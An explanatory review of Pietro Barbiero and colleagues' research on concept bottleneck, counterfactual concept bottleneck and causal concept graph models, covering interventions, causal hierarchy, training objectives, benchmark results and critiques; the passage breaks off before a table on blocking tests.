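# Pietro Barbiero's work on causal and counterfactual concept models

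## Concept bottlenecks and the causal questions they leave open

Pietro Barbiero is a researcher at IBM Research in Zurich who works on interpretability, the part of machine learning that tries to make models' decisions understandable to their users. He and various co-authors have built three neural networks that base their predictions on properties with human names, such as "bone spurs" or "smoker", and that can be used to answer questions about what would happen if one of those properties were different. *Counterfactual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Dominici, Giannini et al., 2024) introduced the first in February 2024, with Barbiero as a co-author. *Causal Concept Graph Models* (Dominici, Barbiero et al., 2025) presented the second, which dates from May 2024, with Barbiero and Gabriele Dominici as equal first authors. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (De Felice, Casanova Flores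 et al., 2025) added the third in March 2025, with Barbiero and Alberto Termine as equal senior authors.

### The bottleneck

All three start from the concept bottleneck model (CBM), which first predicts named properties and then predicts the answer from them. The idea is older, but Koh, Nguyen and colleagues showed in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) how to turn almost any neural network into a CBM.

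An ordinary image classifier goes straight from pixels to a label. A CBM takes two steps. One network, g, maps the input x to a short list of concepts, and a second, f, maps that list to the label. The prediction is f(g(x)), so the label depends on the image only through the concepts. In the medical example of Koh and colleagues, x is a knee x-ray, the concepts are ten clinical findings such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and the label is the severity of the patient's osteoarthritis. As a probability, the model looks like this:

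p(y, c1, ..., cr | x) = p(y | c1, ..., cr) × p(c1 | x) × ... × p(cr | x)

Training requires data in which people have marked the concepts as well as the label, but at test time the model needs only the image. Predicting the label through concepts reduces accuracy surprisingly little, if at all. On the x-rays, the best CBMs had an average error of 0.418 on a four-level severity scale, compared with 0.441 for a standard network. On a task with 200 bird species and 112 concepts, the best CBM misclassified 19.9% of the photographs, compared with 17.5% for a standard network.

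Routing the prediction through concepts lets an expert intervene. If a radiologist notices that the "bone spur" is only an artefact of the image, she can overwrite that value, and f recomputes the grade. Replacing a mispredicted value with the correct one is called a ground-truth intervention. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections and found that accuracy rose well beyond that of a standard model. They also noted that a correction can be expected to work only if the model's "bone spur" concept matches real bone spurs.

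A CBM loses accuracy when its named concepts leave out something the label depends on. To address this, *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) introduced the concept embedding model (CEM). A CEM computes two vectors per concept from the input, one for "present" and one for "absent", and mixes them in proportion to the concept's predicted probability. If the model gives a concept a probability of 0.1 but an expert knows it is present, the expert can set the probability to 1, and the label predictor then receives only the "present" vector for that concept.

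### Two assumptions

Barbiero and his co-authors object to two features of the formula above. Each concept has a separate factor, so the concepts are independent of one another given the input. The label term also includes every concept, so each one is a direct cause of the label. Dominici and colleagues call both assumptions unrealistic.

Suppose a concept bottleneck model (CBM) predicts lung cancer from a patient's scan, using the concepts "smoker" and "cough". It gives "smoker" a probability of 0.2 and "cough" a probability of 0.3. The doctor knows that the patient has smoked for thirty years, so she sets "smoker" to 1. The cancer prediction goes up, but "cough" stays at 0.3 because the model predicts it from the scan alone. Smokers cough more than other people, so "cough" should have gone up too, but in a CBM the doctor has to correct each concept separately.

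The two predictions are independent only in that the model has no path from one concept to the other, so correcting one concept can change only the label. Across many patients the predictions can still rise and fall together, since both come from the same input.

Suppose the doctor sets "cough" to 0 instead. People with lung cancer often cough, so training will probably have given "cough" a positive weight, and the predicted risk falls. As De Felice and colleagues point out, a reader could conclude that reducing coughing reduces cancer. People are more likely to make this mistake about a blood marker than about a cough.

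Koh and colleagues themselves wrote that they study interventions on the predicted concept inside the model, not on the concept in reality, and that a concept need not cause the label. For example, swelling may accompany arthritis without causing it, but correcting the model's value for swelling still improves the prediction. The second assumption is therefore true of how a CBM computes, but false if someone takes that computation as a description of how the disease works.

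The swelling example also poses a problem for the critics, because an effect is often excellent evidence for its cause. A model whose concepts influence one another only from cause to effect cannot use "cough" to detect a cancer, unless the same information reaches the label by another route.

### Setting a variable and seeing it

For a better structure the authors turn to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and in particular to his structural causal model. It consists of the variables that the modeller observes, a set of background factors from outside the model, a probability distribution over those factors, and one equation for each observed variable:

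V_i = f_i(PA_i, U_i)

PA_i stands for the direct causes of V_i (its "parents") and U_i for everything else that affects it. An arrow from each parent to its child gives the causal graph, which here must contain no loops. A toy version for the lung example, in which every value is 0 or 1, might be:

- smoker = U_1
- cancer = smoker × U_2
- cough = the larger of cancer and U_3

U_2 is 1 for a person in whom smoking would lead to cancer, and U_3 is 1 for a person with a cold. (In this toy world non-smokers never get lung cancer.)

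A do-intervention, which Pearl writes do(V = k), replaces the equation for V with the constant k and leaves the other equations unchanged. In the graph, this removes every arrow into V. Under do(cough = 0), the constant 0 replaces the third equation, and cancer doesn't change because its equation doesn't contain cough. But a doctor in the toy world who *observes* that a patient has no cough can rule out cancer.

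Pearl sorts causal questions into three kinds:

- Observational: how common is cancer among people who cough?
- Interventional: how common would cancer be if nobody smoked?
- Counterfactual: this patient smoked and has cancer; would she have it if she had never smoked?

The counterfactual question is the hardest to answer because it is about one person. First, we work out her background factors from what happened. She smoked and has cancer, so her U_2 must be 1. Second, we set smoker to 0. Third, we run the equations again with the same U_2, which gives no cancer. For a healthy smoker, the first step gives U_2 = 0, so never having smoked would have made no difference to his lungs. An interventional answer averages over both kinds of people. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, stress that, in general, evidence good enough for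 one kind of question does not support claims of the next kind up.

People can ask interventional and counterfactual questions about a model as well as about a disease. Dominici and colleagues call a network causally opaque when its users cannot answer such questions about its predictions. To test whether a classifier uses gender when it labels a photograph "doctor", fixing a concept called "gender" works much better than fixing the brightness of one pixel, which reveals almost nothing.

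The usual way to score such a test is the causal concept effect (CaCE), which Goyal and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, defined as the average output with the concept switched on minus the average output with it switched off:

CaCE = E[f | do(C = 1)] − E[f | do(C = 0)]

In *Neural Interpretable Reasoning*, a lecture at Cambridge, Barbiero (2025) calculated the effect of individual concepts on a driving model's decision to brake. The average output for braking is 0.2 with "green light" on and 1 with it off. The effect is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, so a green light makes braking much less likely. For the concept "cowboy", the average is 0.5 either way, so the effect is zero.

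The original definition intervenes on the process that generates the image, so the light changes in the picture itself. With a concept model, it is easier to flip the concept inside the network. Both methods average the effect over all cases, so a concept that raises the prediction in half of them and lowers it equally in the other half scores zero. A large effect means that the model responds strongly to a concept, though the response may still be wrong.

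### Transparent and wrong

Much of this line of work depends on distinguishing two standards for "wrongly". A model is causally transparent when a user can follow the chain of causes within the model that leads to its decision. It is causally reliable when the structure of that decision matches the causal mechanisms of the world.

Dominici and colleagues illustrate the gap with a model that predicts heart attacks by this rule:

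lung cancer → smoking → heart attack

In reality smoking causes lung cancer, but a rule that infers smoking from lung cancer can still predict well, since people with lung cancer have often smoked. The rule is also transparent, so a user who asks what the model would predict without the lung cancer can trace how the estimate for smoking drops and lowers the estimate for a heart attack. This explains the model correctly but makes no sense as medical advice, because removing a tumour does not undo the effects of years of smoking.

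How much this matters depends on how the model is used. Transparency is enough to check whether a loan model relies on gender, but deciding what to change about a patient also requires reliability. Inspecting the model can't establish that, and data alone usually can't either. De Felice and colleagues note that observations alone cannot in general identify a single causal graph, so experts or the scientific literature must supply the direction of some arrows.

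The counterfactual CBM keeps every concept as a direct input to the label and adds a generator of alternative concept values. The causal concept graph model is designed for transparency, and explicitly not to identify the true causes. The causally reliable CBM is also designed to represent causes in the real world.

### Control, and an objection

Barbiero describes the larger aim as controlling deep networks and making sure that their behaviour meets human requirements. In *Neural Symbolic Interpretability*, a talk at Cambridge on 12 February 2026, he presented causally transparent concept models as an example of how to do this (Barbiero, 2026).

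A position paper from the month before, *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026), supplies the theory. It defines an interpretable model by four "symmetries", meaning transformations that preserve some structure. In plain terms, the user can predict the model's outputs, the model keeps only the information the task needs, its concepts mean what they mean to the user, and it belongs to a class of models the user can reason about. For example, a linear model meets the last condition for someone who thinks in linear terms, but a model with many interacting terms does not.

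The paper then treats alignment, interventions and counterfactuals as one kind of inference, Bayesian inversion. A probabilistic model ordinarily runs from causes to results. Inversion runs it backwards to find which values of the unknown parts fit a given result. Alignment, which here means teaching the model human concepts, finds the parameters that would reproduce the concept labels people have given. An intervention starts with the model's own estimate of a concept and updates it on evidence from the user. It is a ground-truth intervention if that evidence is the correct value, and a do-intervention if it is a constant the user chose. A counterfactual starts with the backward step from the smoking example, in which we inferred the patient's U_2 from her cancer.

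The approach is attractive because one algorithm could in principle serve all three purposes. But observing a concept's value is still different from setting it. Observing that a patient has no cough would also change the estimate for cancer. To represent a correction with Bayes' rule, the authors discard the concept's causes and let the new value override the model's estimate, which is Pearl's removal of the arrows into that concept, written in different notation.

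Joshi and colleagues objected in February 2026 that this definition leaves unclear how a broken symmetry leads to a concrete failure. If a model's "smoker" concept really tracks age, it doesn't mean what the doctor means by it, so the model fails the definition. But one can't tell from the definition which patients the model will get wrong or how far off the doctor's correction will be. Barbiero and colleagues do name some consequences, for instance that concept models with an unrestricted network as label predictor often behave arbitrarily, but these fall short of testable predictions.

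Joshi and colleagues add that choosing symmetries to suit humans may lead researchers to overlook structure that matches no human concept but still affects behaviour. This worry applies less to a strict bottleneck, which predicts the label from concept values alone, than to concept embeddings, whose vectors can carry other information.

The position paper rebuts three other objections, including the view that interpretability will never have a universal mathematical definition, but it does not rebut these two. The closest thing to a reply is *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, June 2026), which turns each symmetry in a revised set into a constraint that also measures how badly a model breaks that symmetry. The paper does not cite Joshi and colleagues.

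## Counterfactual Concept Bottleneck Models

A CBM can predict a diagnosis and recompute it after a radiologist changes one of the concepts. The counterfactual concept bottleneck model (CF-CBM) can also propose concept values that would have led to a different diagnosis. Dominici and colleagues built it to answer three questions: what the label is ("What?"), how changing a concept would affect the label ("How?"), and what would have to differ for the model to predict another label that the user names ("Why not?").

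"Counterfactual Concept Bottleneck Models" uses the example of a chest X-ray of a patient who may have a pneumothorax, meaning air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. The model has two concepts, "collapsed lung" and "visible pleural line". The pleural line is the edge of the lung, which shows on an X-ray when air has pushed it away from the chest wall. The model predicts that both are present and labels the scan "pneumothorax". To see how the label would change without a collapsed lung, a radiologist sets that concept to 0, and the label stays the same. She then asks why the label is not "no pneumothorax". The model returns new values, with "collapsed lung" still at 1 and "visible pleural line" at 0.

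With an ordinary CBM she could have found this answer by trial and error, since two concepts leave only three other combinations to try. But one of the datasets in the paper has 118 concepts, and so about 3 × 10^35 combinations. Searching over pixels instead would not help her much either, because the result is often an image that looks the same as the original or has small changes scattered over thousands of pixels.

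### How the model produces an alternative

The CF-CBM trains a network to propose the alternative directly:

1. From the image, the model computes the mean and variance of a bell curve and draws a vector z from it.
2. A concept predictor turns z into concept values, and a label predictor turns those into a label.
3. The user requests a different label. From z, the predicted concepts, the predicted label and the requested label, the model computes a second bell curve and draws a vector z' from it.
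4. The same concept predictor turns z' into alternative concept values, and the same label predictor turns those into a label.

Sharing the two predictors matters because the label for the alternative then comes from the rule that produced the original diagnosis.

The model uses the vectors z and z' to capture dependencies between concepts. For example, a bird with a white belly usually has a white breast. A table of probabilities for every combination of 118 concepts would be too large to store, but given the vector, the model can predict each concept separately. It can offer the user one suggestion by taking the most probable z', or several to choose from by sampling z' repeatedly.

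During training, the model receives a randomly chosen label as the "request" for each image. It then maximises this sum, in which each λ is a weight that the researchers set:

λ1 log p(c | z) + log p(y | c) − λ2 KL[q(z | x), p(z)] + λ3 log p(y' | c') − λ4 KL[q(z' | z, c, y, y'), p(z' | z, c, y)] − λ5 KL[q(z | x), q(z' | z, c, y, y')] − λ6 KL[p(z), p(z' | z, c, y)]

Here c and y are the true concepts and label, and c' and y' are the alternative concepts and the requested label. KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when they are identical. In words:

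- The first two terms reward correct concepts and a correct label, as in any CBM.
- The λ2 term keeps z close to a standard bell curve.
- The λ3 term rewards alternative concepts that lead to the requested label.
- The λ4 term keeps z' close to what the model would expect of an alternative to this case before it knows the request.
- The λ5 term keeps z' close to z. Since one concept predictor reads both vectors, similar vectors give mostly the same concepts.
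- The λ6 term does something similar for the distributions that the model expects in advance. The authors found that it made little difference.

The data contain no correct answer for the alternative concepts, so no term compares them with one. No term counts how many concepts change either, so the model learns to make few changes only indirectly, through the distance between the two vectors.

The λ5 weight therefore has to be chosen carefully. On a task of adding two handwritten digits, one setting that favoured reaching the requested label reached it 99.1% of the time and changed 19.0% of the concepts. A setting that favoured few changes, with λ5 raised from 0.55 to 0.70, changed only 6.1% of the concepts but reached the requested label 74.4% of the time.

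### How good the alternatives are

Dominici and colleagues tested the model on five datasets, with five training runs each. The dSprites images show simple shapes, and the task is to say whether at least one is a square or a heart. In MNIST addition, the task is to add two digits. CUB has photographs of 200 bird species, CIFAR10 has everyday objects in ten classes, and the last dataset has chest X-rays. For comparison, they adapted four existing counterfactual generators to work on the concepts of a CBM. BayCon and C-CHVAE search for a counterfactual step by step, while VAE-CF and VCNet generate one directly.

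The main measure is validity, the percentage of alternatives that lead the model to predict the requested label:

| Dataset | Best of the four generators | CF-CBM |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| MNIST addition | 94.7 | 96.4 |
| CUB | 95.2 | 99.0 |
| CIFAR10 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Chest X-rays | 100.0 | 99.9 |

Averaged over all five datasets, the CF-CBM reaches 99.1% and VCNet, the best single generator, reaches 96.6%. An earlier version of the paper, *Climbing the Ladder of Interpretability with Counterfactual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues, 2024), gave averages of 98.5% and 94.3% for the first three datasets alone. The CF-CBM's advantage comes entirely from MNIST addition and CUB, which have the most labels.

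Validity is also an easy test for this model because the model is trained to produce valid counterfactuals, and its label predictor can adapt to the generator while both are learning. A high score means that the predictor and generator agree, but a valid counterfactual can still describe an impossible bird.

The examples in the appendix are better evidence that the alternatives make sense. For MNIST addition, VCNet sometimes switched off every digit and still got a label of 12. The CF-CBM's three most common alternatives are all real pairs of digits, and each changes as few digits as the requested sum allows. For instance, it changed 0 and 1 to 0 and 2 for a sum of 2, but had to replace both digits to get from 5 and 0 to a sum of 15.

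The smallest change can still involve many concepts. To turn a Harris's sparrow into a western gull, the model kept only three of the 26 concepts it had found in the photograph, switched off the other 23 and switched on 22 new ones. These changes are a fair description of how the two birds differ, but they make a long explanation.

The X-ray examples are more worrying. In one, the model changes its prediction from "no pneumothorax" to "pneumothorax" partly by switching *off* "absent lung markings", although radiologists look for missing lung markings as a sign of pneumothorax. The concept labels for this dataset came from an image-and-text model called CXR-CLIP, not from radiologists, so the names may not match the findings well.

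Adding the generator slightly lowers accuracy on some tasks, as measured by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Compared with a standard CBM, the score for labels fell from 98.4% to 97.0% on MNIST addition and from 93.0% to 91.4% on CUB. It rose from 89.4% to 92.0% on the X-rays, where a network without concepts scored 95.1%.

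The CF-CBM is much faster than the search-based methods BayCon and C-CHVAE. On dSprites, which has only seven concepts, they needed over a minute, while the CF-CBM took less than a second. On CUB, they needed up to a few hours and the CF-CBM a few seconds. VAE-CF and VCNet took about as long as the CF-CBM.

### Correcting the label instead of the concepts

The same generator can also work backwards from a known diagnosis. Suppose the model predicts a pneumothorax, but later tests show that the patient never had one. The doctor enters "no pneumothorax" as the requested label, and the model generates concepts in which the pleural line is absent. When she checks the scan again, she may find that the "line" was a fold of skin. Dominici and colleagues call this a task-driven intervention, meant for cases where a user can recognise a wrong label more easily than a wrong concept. Their own example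 is Parkinson's disease, where a doctor may know that the diagnosis is wrong without knowing anything about the patient's genetic pathways.

However, several corrections are often consistent with the correct label. If the model reads two digits as 3 and 5 and the user says that the sum is 9, the true pair could be 4 and 5 or 3 and 6. The training objective favours a small change that produces the right label, but the model's actual mistake may have been larger.

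To test the method, the authors flipped concept values at random, gave the model the true label and compared its proposal with the true concepts. They report that the model beat the other generators by up to 78 percentage points, and that its score stayed about the same as they increased the share of flipped values from 10% to 50%. The proposals' absolute accuracy is unclear, because the paper defines the score as the share of proposals that match the true concepts, which cannot be negative, but plots it on axes that start at −100.

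### Does joint training make the model ignore irrelevant concepts?

The most interesting claim in the paper is that training the generator together with the CBM changes how the CBM makes its decisions. To test this, the authors built a version of dSprites with a misleading clue. The label still depended only on shape, but in 85% of the positive images the objects were green, and in 85% of the negative ones they were red or blue. They then measured the causal concept effect (CaCE) of each concept, the average change in the prediction when that concept is switched on. The table compares a standard CBM, with the generator added afterwards, to the jointly trained model (the ± values are standard errors):

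| Training | Colour | Shape 1 | Shape 2 | Shape 3 | Two objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator added afterwards | 0.17 ± 0.03 | 0.16 ± 0.03 | 0.13 ± 0.03 | 0.16 ± 0.03 | 0.04 ± 0.01 |
| Joint training | 0.02 ± 0.01 | 0.30 ± 0.15 | 0.18 ± 0.08 | 0.32 ± 0.09 | 0.16 ± 0.07 |

The standard CBM relied on colour, an irrelevant concept, as much as on shape, and joint training almost removed the effect of colour. That drop is large and clear, but the increases for the shapes are much less certain, since the first two are no bigger than the standard error. The effect of "two objects" also rose fourfold, so joint training may have made the model more sensitive to a concept that the authors call irrelevant when they criticise another generator for changing it.

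Dominici and colleagues attribute the result to the generator having to change the label by altering as few concepts as possible. They argue that this favours a label predictor that relies on a few decisive concepts, so that changing the shape alone is enough. This explains why the model would use fewer concepts, but not why it would keep shape and drop colour. It probably keeps shape because shape always gives the right label in this dataset, while colour is often wrong. If every positive image had been green, the model could have settled on colour just as well.

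In the published abstract, Dominici and colleagues make the stronger claim that joint training "significantly increases the causal effect of concept interventions on class predictions". Their measurements on the other datasets support a narrower claim. For the most influential 10% of concepts, the mean effect rose from 0.159 to 0.183 on MNIST addition and from 0.0093 to 0.0131 on CUB. For the least influential half, it fell from 0.031 to 0.026 on MNIST addition (not statistically significant) and from 0.0016 to 0.0013 on CUB.

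So joint training concentrates the effect in fewer concepts. Changing an important concept will move the prediction more than it would without joint training, but changing a minor one may move it less. The paper doesn't measure how much accuracy improves when an expert corrects mispredicted concepts one by one, which is the usual test of a CBM.

### Advice without a causal graph

Dominici and colleagues use "counterfactual" in the sense of Sandra Wachter and colleagues, who defined a counterfactual explanation as the closest data point to which a classifier gives a different label. This nearest-change counterfactual differs from Pearl's structural counterfactual, which also includes everything else that would have changed as a result of the change. A structural counterfactual requires a causal graph, and the CF-CBM has none linking its concepts.

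In the paper's loan example, an applicant asks what she would need to change to get a loan, and the model suggests saving 10% more each month. According to the paper, she can then act on this to reach her goal. She will get the loan if the bank uses the same model to decide and her savings are the only concept that changes. But to save more, she may take a second job, which changes her income and working hours, or she may stop paying off a debt. Any of these could be another concept in the model and could make approval more or less likely, but the CF-CBM cannot predict these changes.

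The model does learn which concepts tend to occur together, so it might suggest a higher income along with higher savings. She still couldn't tell whether saving more would raise her income, whether she would have to raise it separately, or whether people with savings tend to earn more.

The chest X-ray example has the same problem in a simpler form. The pleural line is visible because there is air around the lung, so removing the line from the image would not treat the patient. "Counterfactual Concept Bottleneck Models" states that it asks about the model's decisions and does not try to discover the true causes in the data, but its loan example implies a stronger claim.

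In *From Black-box to Causal-box*, Hwang, Pan and Bareinboim formally define a model as causally interpretable if counterfactual questions about its predictions can be answered from the model and observational data. Neither black-box nor concept-based models meet this condition in general.

Dominici and colleagues list other limitations. The generator only approximates the data distribution, so it can miss the smallest change that an exact search would find. The model needs concept labels from people or another model. Like other CBMs, it can reach the right label through the wrong concepts, its concepts can carry information that does not belong to them, and its list of concepts may be incomplete. *Spatial Compositional Counterfactuals in Concept Bottleneck Models* adds that such models identify which concepts must change but not where in the image, and proposes a model that edits a map of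 each concept.

None of the experiments involved human users. The paper measures "user effort" by counting changed concepts, which treats every change as equally hard, even though an applicant can save a little more each month far more easily than she can double her income. It is still an open question whether a radiologist would understand the classifier better with these alternatives than by switching concepts on and off herself.

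## Causal Concept Graph Models

The causal concept graph model (Causal CGM) learns arrows between concepts, which the CF-CBM lacks. In *Causal Concept Graph Models*, Dominici and colleagues treat the concepts and the label as variables of the same kind. Any variable, such as "smoker", "lung cancer" or "cough", may help predict any other, and the model learns during training which ones do.

### Two copies of every variable

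If every variable may depend on every other, the model needs a value for "cough" before it can compute "cancer", and a value for "cancer" before it can compute "cough". The authors avoid this circle with two layers, each containing every variable once. The model fills the first layer from the image alone, as a CBM does. It then predicts each variable in the second layer from the first-layer copies of the others:

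p(v, v', u | x) = product over all i of p(v_i | parents of v_i among the copies, u_i) × p(v'_i | u_i) × p(u_i | x)

Here x is the image, v'_i is the first-layer copy of variable i, and v_i is its second-layer copy. The vector u_i is the exogenous embedding, which serves as Pearl's background factor U_i. A variable is never its own parent, so v'_i is not an input to v_i.

As in a CEM, the model passes on each variable's value as a vector computed from the image, so a child variable receives more information than whether its parent is true or false.

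Suppose training has produced the graph smoker → cancer → cough. With two layers, a doctor who corrects the first-layer "smoker" changes "cancer" in the second layer, but the change never reaches "cough", because "cough" depends on the first-layer copy of "cancer". At test time the model therefore unfolds the graph:

1. It computes "smoker" from its embedding, since "smoker" has no parents.
2. It computes "cancer" from that value.
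3. It computes "cough" from the "cancer" value it has just produced, and ignores the first-layer copy.

Theorem 3.2 in the paper justifies the third step. For every variable that is neither a root (a variable without parents) nor the child of a root,

p(v_i | parents among the copies, u_i) = p(v_i | parents in the second layer, u_i)

In the example, "cough" is such a variable. The proof is that a copy and its original are by definition the same variable, so both sides equal the same entry in the same table of probabilities. If a patient with cancer has a 70% chance of coughing, that chance is the same whichever layer the value of "cancer" comes from.

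The theorem does not guarantee that the two layers agree about a particular scan. One estimate of "cancer" comes from the image and the other from "smoker", and they match only when both equal the true label. Such disagreement seems to do little harm in practice. When Dominici and colleagues varied the number of unfolding steps from one to three on a synthetic benchmark, accuracy changed by at most 1.2 percentage points.

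### Learning the arrows

A table of weights holds one number for each possible arrow. The weight on the arrow from v_j to v_i starts at the conditional entropy of v_i given v_j, which measures how uncertain we remain about v_i once we know v_j:

H(v_i | v_j) = −Σ p(v_i = b, v_j = c) log p(v_i = b | v_j = c)

The authors chose conditional entropy because it differs between the two directions. If half of a population smokes, half of the smokers have lung cancer and nobody else does, the entropy of cancer given smoking is 0.5 bits and the entropy of smoking given cancer is 0.69 bits.

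This asymmetry is not evidence of which variable is the cause, because H(A | B) − H(B | A) always equals H(A) − H(B), which depends only on how uncertain each variable is on its own. The formula as printed also gives the largest starting weights to the least informative parents, since the entropy is zero when v_j determines v_i completely. Dominici and colleagues don't comment on this. Training adjusts the weights afterwards, so their starting values may not matter much.

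During training, a threshold γ sets every weight below it to zero. It starts at 0.1, and the model learns it along with everything else. A penalty then discourages loops:

L2(A) = Tr((I + (β/k) A·A)^k) − k

A is the table after thresholding, A·A squares each weight separately, k is the number of variables, β is a constant and Tr adds up the diagonal. Raising the table to a power multiplies the weights along each path, and the diagonal contains the totals for paths that return to their starting point. If there are no loops, no path returns and the penalty is zero. For two variables with weights p and q on opposite arrows, and β = 1, the penalty is p²q²/2, which is zero only when at least one of the arrows has zero weight. If a weak loop remains after training, the authors delete its weakest arrow.

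Training minimises the average of this sum:

−log p(v' | u) − λ1 log p(v | do(v' = v), u) + λ2 L2(A)

The first term trains the model to predict the copies from the image, and the second trains it to predict each variable from its parents. The do-intervention in the second term replaces the model's estimates of the parents with their true labels. Without it, the model would learn to predict "cough" from an estimate such as 0.63 for "cancer", and training could adjust the decimals to carry extra information about the image. Using the true labels prevents this, though the embeddings can still carry such information. It also prepares the model for interventions by doctors, who will supply a 0 or 1.

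Since each equation learns from true parent values, the authors suggest training two graphs, such as a → b and b → c, separately and joining them later. The joined chain gives the right effect of a on c only if a affects c solely through b.

In the experiments, Dominici and colleagues also added a reward for large causal concept effects. It raised the average effect from 7.0 to 14.5 points on one dataset and from 6.9 to 17.5 on another, but the effect fell from 2.9 to 2.2 on photographs of faces. A large effect in a Causal CGM is therefore partly a result of this reward. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026), which proposes its own training losses for causal effects, describes driving and measuring the effect of each node in such graphs as a natural extension.

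Anyone who already has a causal graph can fix it before training. Barbiero and his coauthors tested this with graphs from GRaSP, a causal discovery algorithm that infers the arrows from the labels.

### Intervening on a small graph

Suppose a trained model has these arrows:

- smoker → cancer → cough
- smoker → bronchitis → cough

**Ground-truth intervention.** Suppose the model gives "cancer" a probability of 0.2, but a biopsy has found a lung tumour. The doctor sets "cancer" to 1, and the model recomputes "cough", which a CBM would not do. Corrections only follow the graph's arrows from cause to effect, so the estimate for "smoker" doesn't change, although a doctor who learns of a lung tumour would think smoking more likely.

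**Do-intervention.** Under do(cancer = 0), the model fixes "cancer" at 0, removes the arrow from "smoker" to "cancer" and recomputes "cough". Under do(smoker = 0), it recomputes everything downstream, which can override a value of "cancer" that the doctor has already corrected.

Causal Concept Graph Models can answer structural counterfactual questions, such as whether a patient who smokes and coughs would be coughing if she had never smoked. The model follows Pearl's three steps: it finds her exogenous embeddings (abduction), sets "smoker" to 0 (action) and reruns the equations (prediction).

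The abduction step is weaker than Pearl's. Dominici and colleagues describe it as finding background factors consistent with the observed values. But in the first version of the paper, *Causal Concept Embedding Models* (Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues, 2024), the equation is u = ζ(x), where ζ is the network that processes the image. If the model misses a cancer that the doctor knows about, her knowledge never enters the embeddings. The result is the same as a do-intervention on this one scan. It is a sound answer about what the model would have predicted, which is all Dominici and colleagues need to audit a model. But it uses less of the patient's history than the word "counterfactual" suggests.

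To block the effect of "smoker" on "cough", a user fixes all the children of "smoker", here "cancer" and "bronchitis". Fixing "cancer" alone would leave the path through "bronchitis" open.

Causal Concept Graph Models are meant to help users check for fairness. In one example, a model infers a person's income partly from gender and then uses income to predict the risk of a heart attack. A user who can see the arrow from gender to income can remove it. If gender isn't an ancestor of the decision, the graph alone is enough to show that no do-intervention on gender can change the decision.

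### Accuracy

Dominici and colleagues used four datasets. Checkmark is a synthetic table of three numbers, with concepts for their signs. Their version of dSprites shows a square or a heart, whose shape and position partly determine its size and colour. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities with labels such as "smiling" and "wearing lipstick". For CIFAR-10, a vision-language model supplied the concepts. The table gives accuracy in per cent over all variables, concepts and labels together:

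| Model | Checkmark | dSprites | CelebA | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 90.15 | 99.53 | 79.55 | 94.85 |
| CBM | 90.34 | 99.55 | 79.00 | 92.17 |
| CEM | 89.09 | 99.48 | 79.17 | 92.04 |
| Causal CGM, graph from GRaSP | 89.43 | 99.40 | 78.42 | not run |
| Causal CGM, graph learnt end to end | 88.24 | 99.44 | 78.23 | 93.32 |

The authors conclude that Causal CGMs match the performance of opaque models, and they give "within one percentage point" as an example of a competitive result. By that standard, the end-to-end model is competitive only on dSprites. It trails the black box by 1.9 points on Checkmark, 1.3 on CelebA and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. The Checkmark gap may be noise, since results there vary by about 1.3 points between runs, but the other two gaps are well outside the variation between runs. The losses are still small, and on CIFAR-10 the model beats both the CBM and the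 CEM by more than a point.

Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested the Causal CGM independently in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* and found much larger losses on two versions of FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. When the model had to discover its own graph, it scored 68.8% and 67.9%, compared with 92.7% for a black box, and its results varied widely between runs. With a graph supplied by the researchers, it scored 90.7% and 90.3%. On a CelebA task, predicting whether someone is smiling, the model scored 81.7% with a self-discovered graph, compared with 78.5% for the black box.

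Kalampalikis and colleagues were promoting a rival model and ran the Causal CGM with its published settings, so more tuning might have helped. Still, the difference between the two kinds of graph is too large to ignore. The difficulty on FashionMNIST seems to be finding a good graph, because the same architecture works well once it has one.

The two teams also disagree about how much computing time and memory the model needs. Dominici and colleagues said that computing time grows at most quadratically with the number of variables, and reported slightly longer training on a benchmark with up to 100 concepts. Kalampalikis and colleagues found that training took 9 and 20 times as long as for a CBM on the two FashionMNIST tasks, and used at least several hundred times as much memory. They found the model too slow to run on the bird photographs of CUB. GRaSP required too much computation for CIFAR-10,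 which explains the gap in the table.

In another test, Dominici and colleagues removed up to 90% of the relevant concepts from a synthetic dataset. The CBM's accuracy dropped, while the Causal CGM's held steady. The steady accuracy is useful for prediction, but it means the embeddings carry information that the named concepts lack.

### Corrections that spread

The graph's practical advantage should appear when an expert corrects a mistake. To measure it, Dominici and colleagues disturbed the inputs until the models made more errors, then corrected some variables and recorded the models' accuracy on the rest.

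On CelebA, seven corrections raised the Causal CGM's accuracy on the uncorrected variables by about 15 points, while the CBM and CEM needed every concept corrected for a similar gain. This measure favours the Causal CGM because the uncorrected variables include other concepts, which a correction in a CBM can never improve. The authors report a gain of up to 25 points for concepts alone, but the axis of the accompanying CelebA plot is labelled only up to 10.

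Comparing the models on the final label is fairer, since all three can improve it. On that label, the Causal CGM needed three or four corrections to match what the CEM achieved with ten and the CBM with eleven. The authors corrected the variables with the most descendants first in the Causal CGM, and the worst-predicted concepts first in the other two. Earlier work had found the second order highly effective, so the Causal CGM probably needed fewer corrections because of its graph, which shows in advance which concepts can affect the label.

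The benefit depends on the data and the graph. It was slight on Checkmark, which has only four variables. On CIFAR-10, the CBM did better once every concept had been corrected. The authors attribute this partly to unusual embeddings produced by their perturbed inputs. When the graph was learnt end to end, the gains for the CelebA label varied a good deal because different runs learnt different graphs.

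In tests by Kalampalikis and colleagues, the model that discovered its own graph performed poorly at first and improved substantially only after most of its concepts were corrected. On CelebA, corrected Causal CGMs outperformed even a linear classifier trained on the true concepts.

### Why blocking leaves exactly nothing

For the blocking test, Dominici and colleagues picked a parent and a child in the graph, fixed the child, changed the parent and measured the effect on a variable further down. They divided this effect by the effect before blocking. A result of 0% means that blocking removed the influence completely, and 100% means that it changed nothing:

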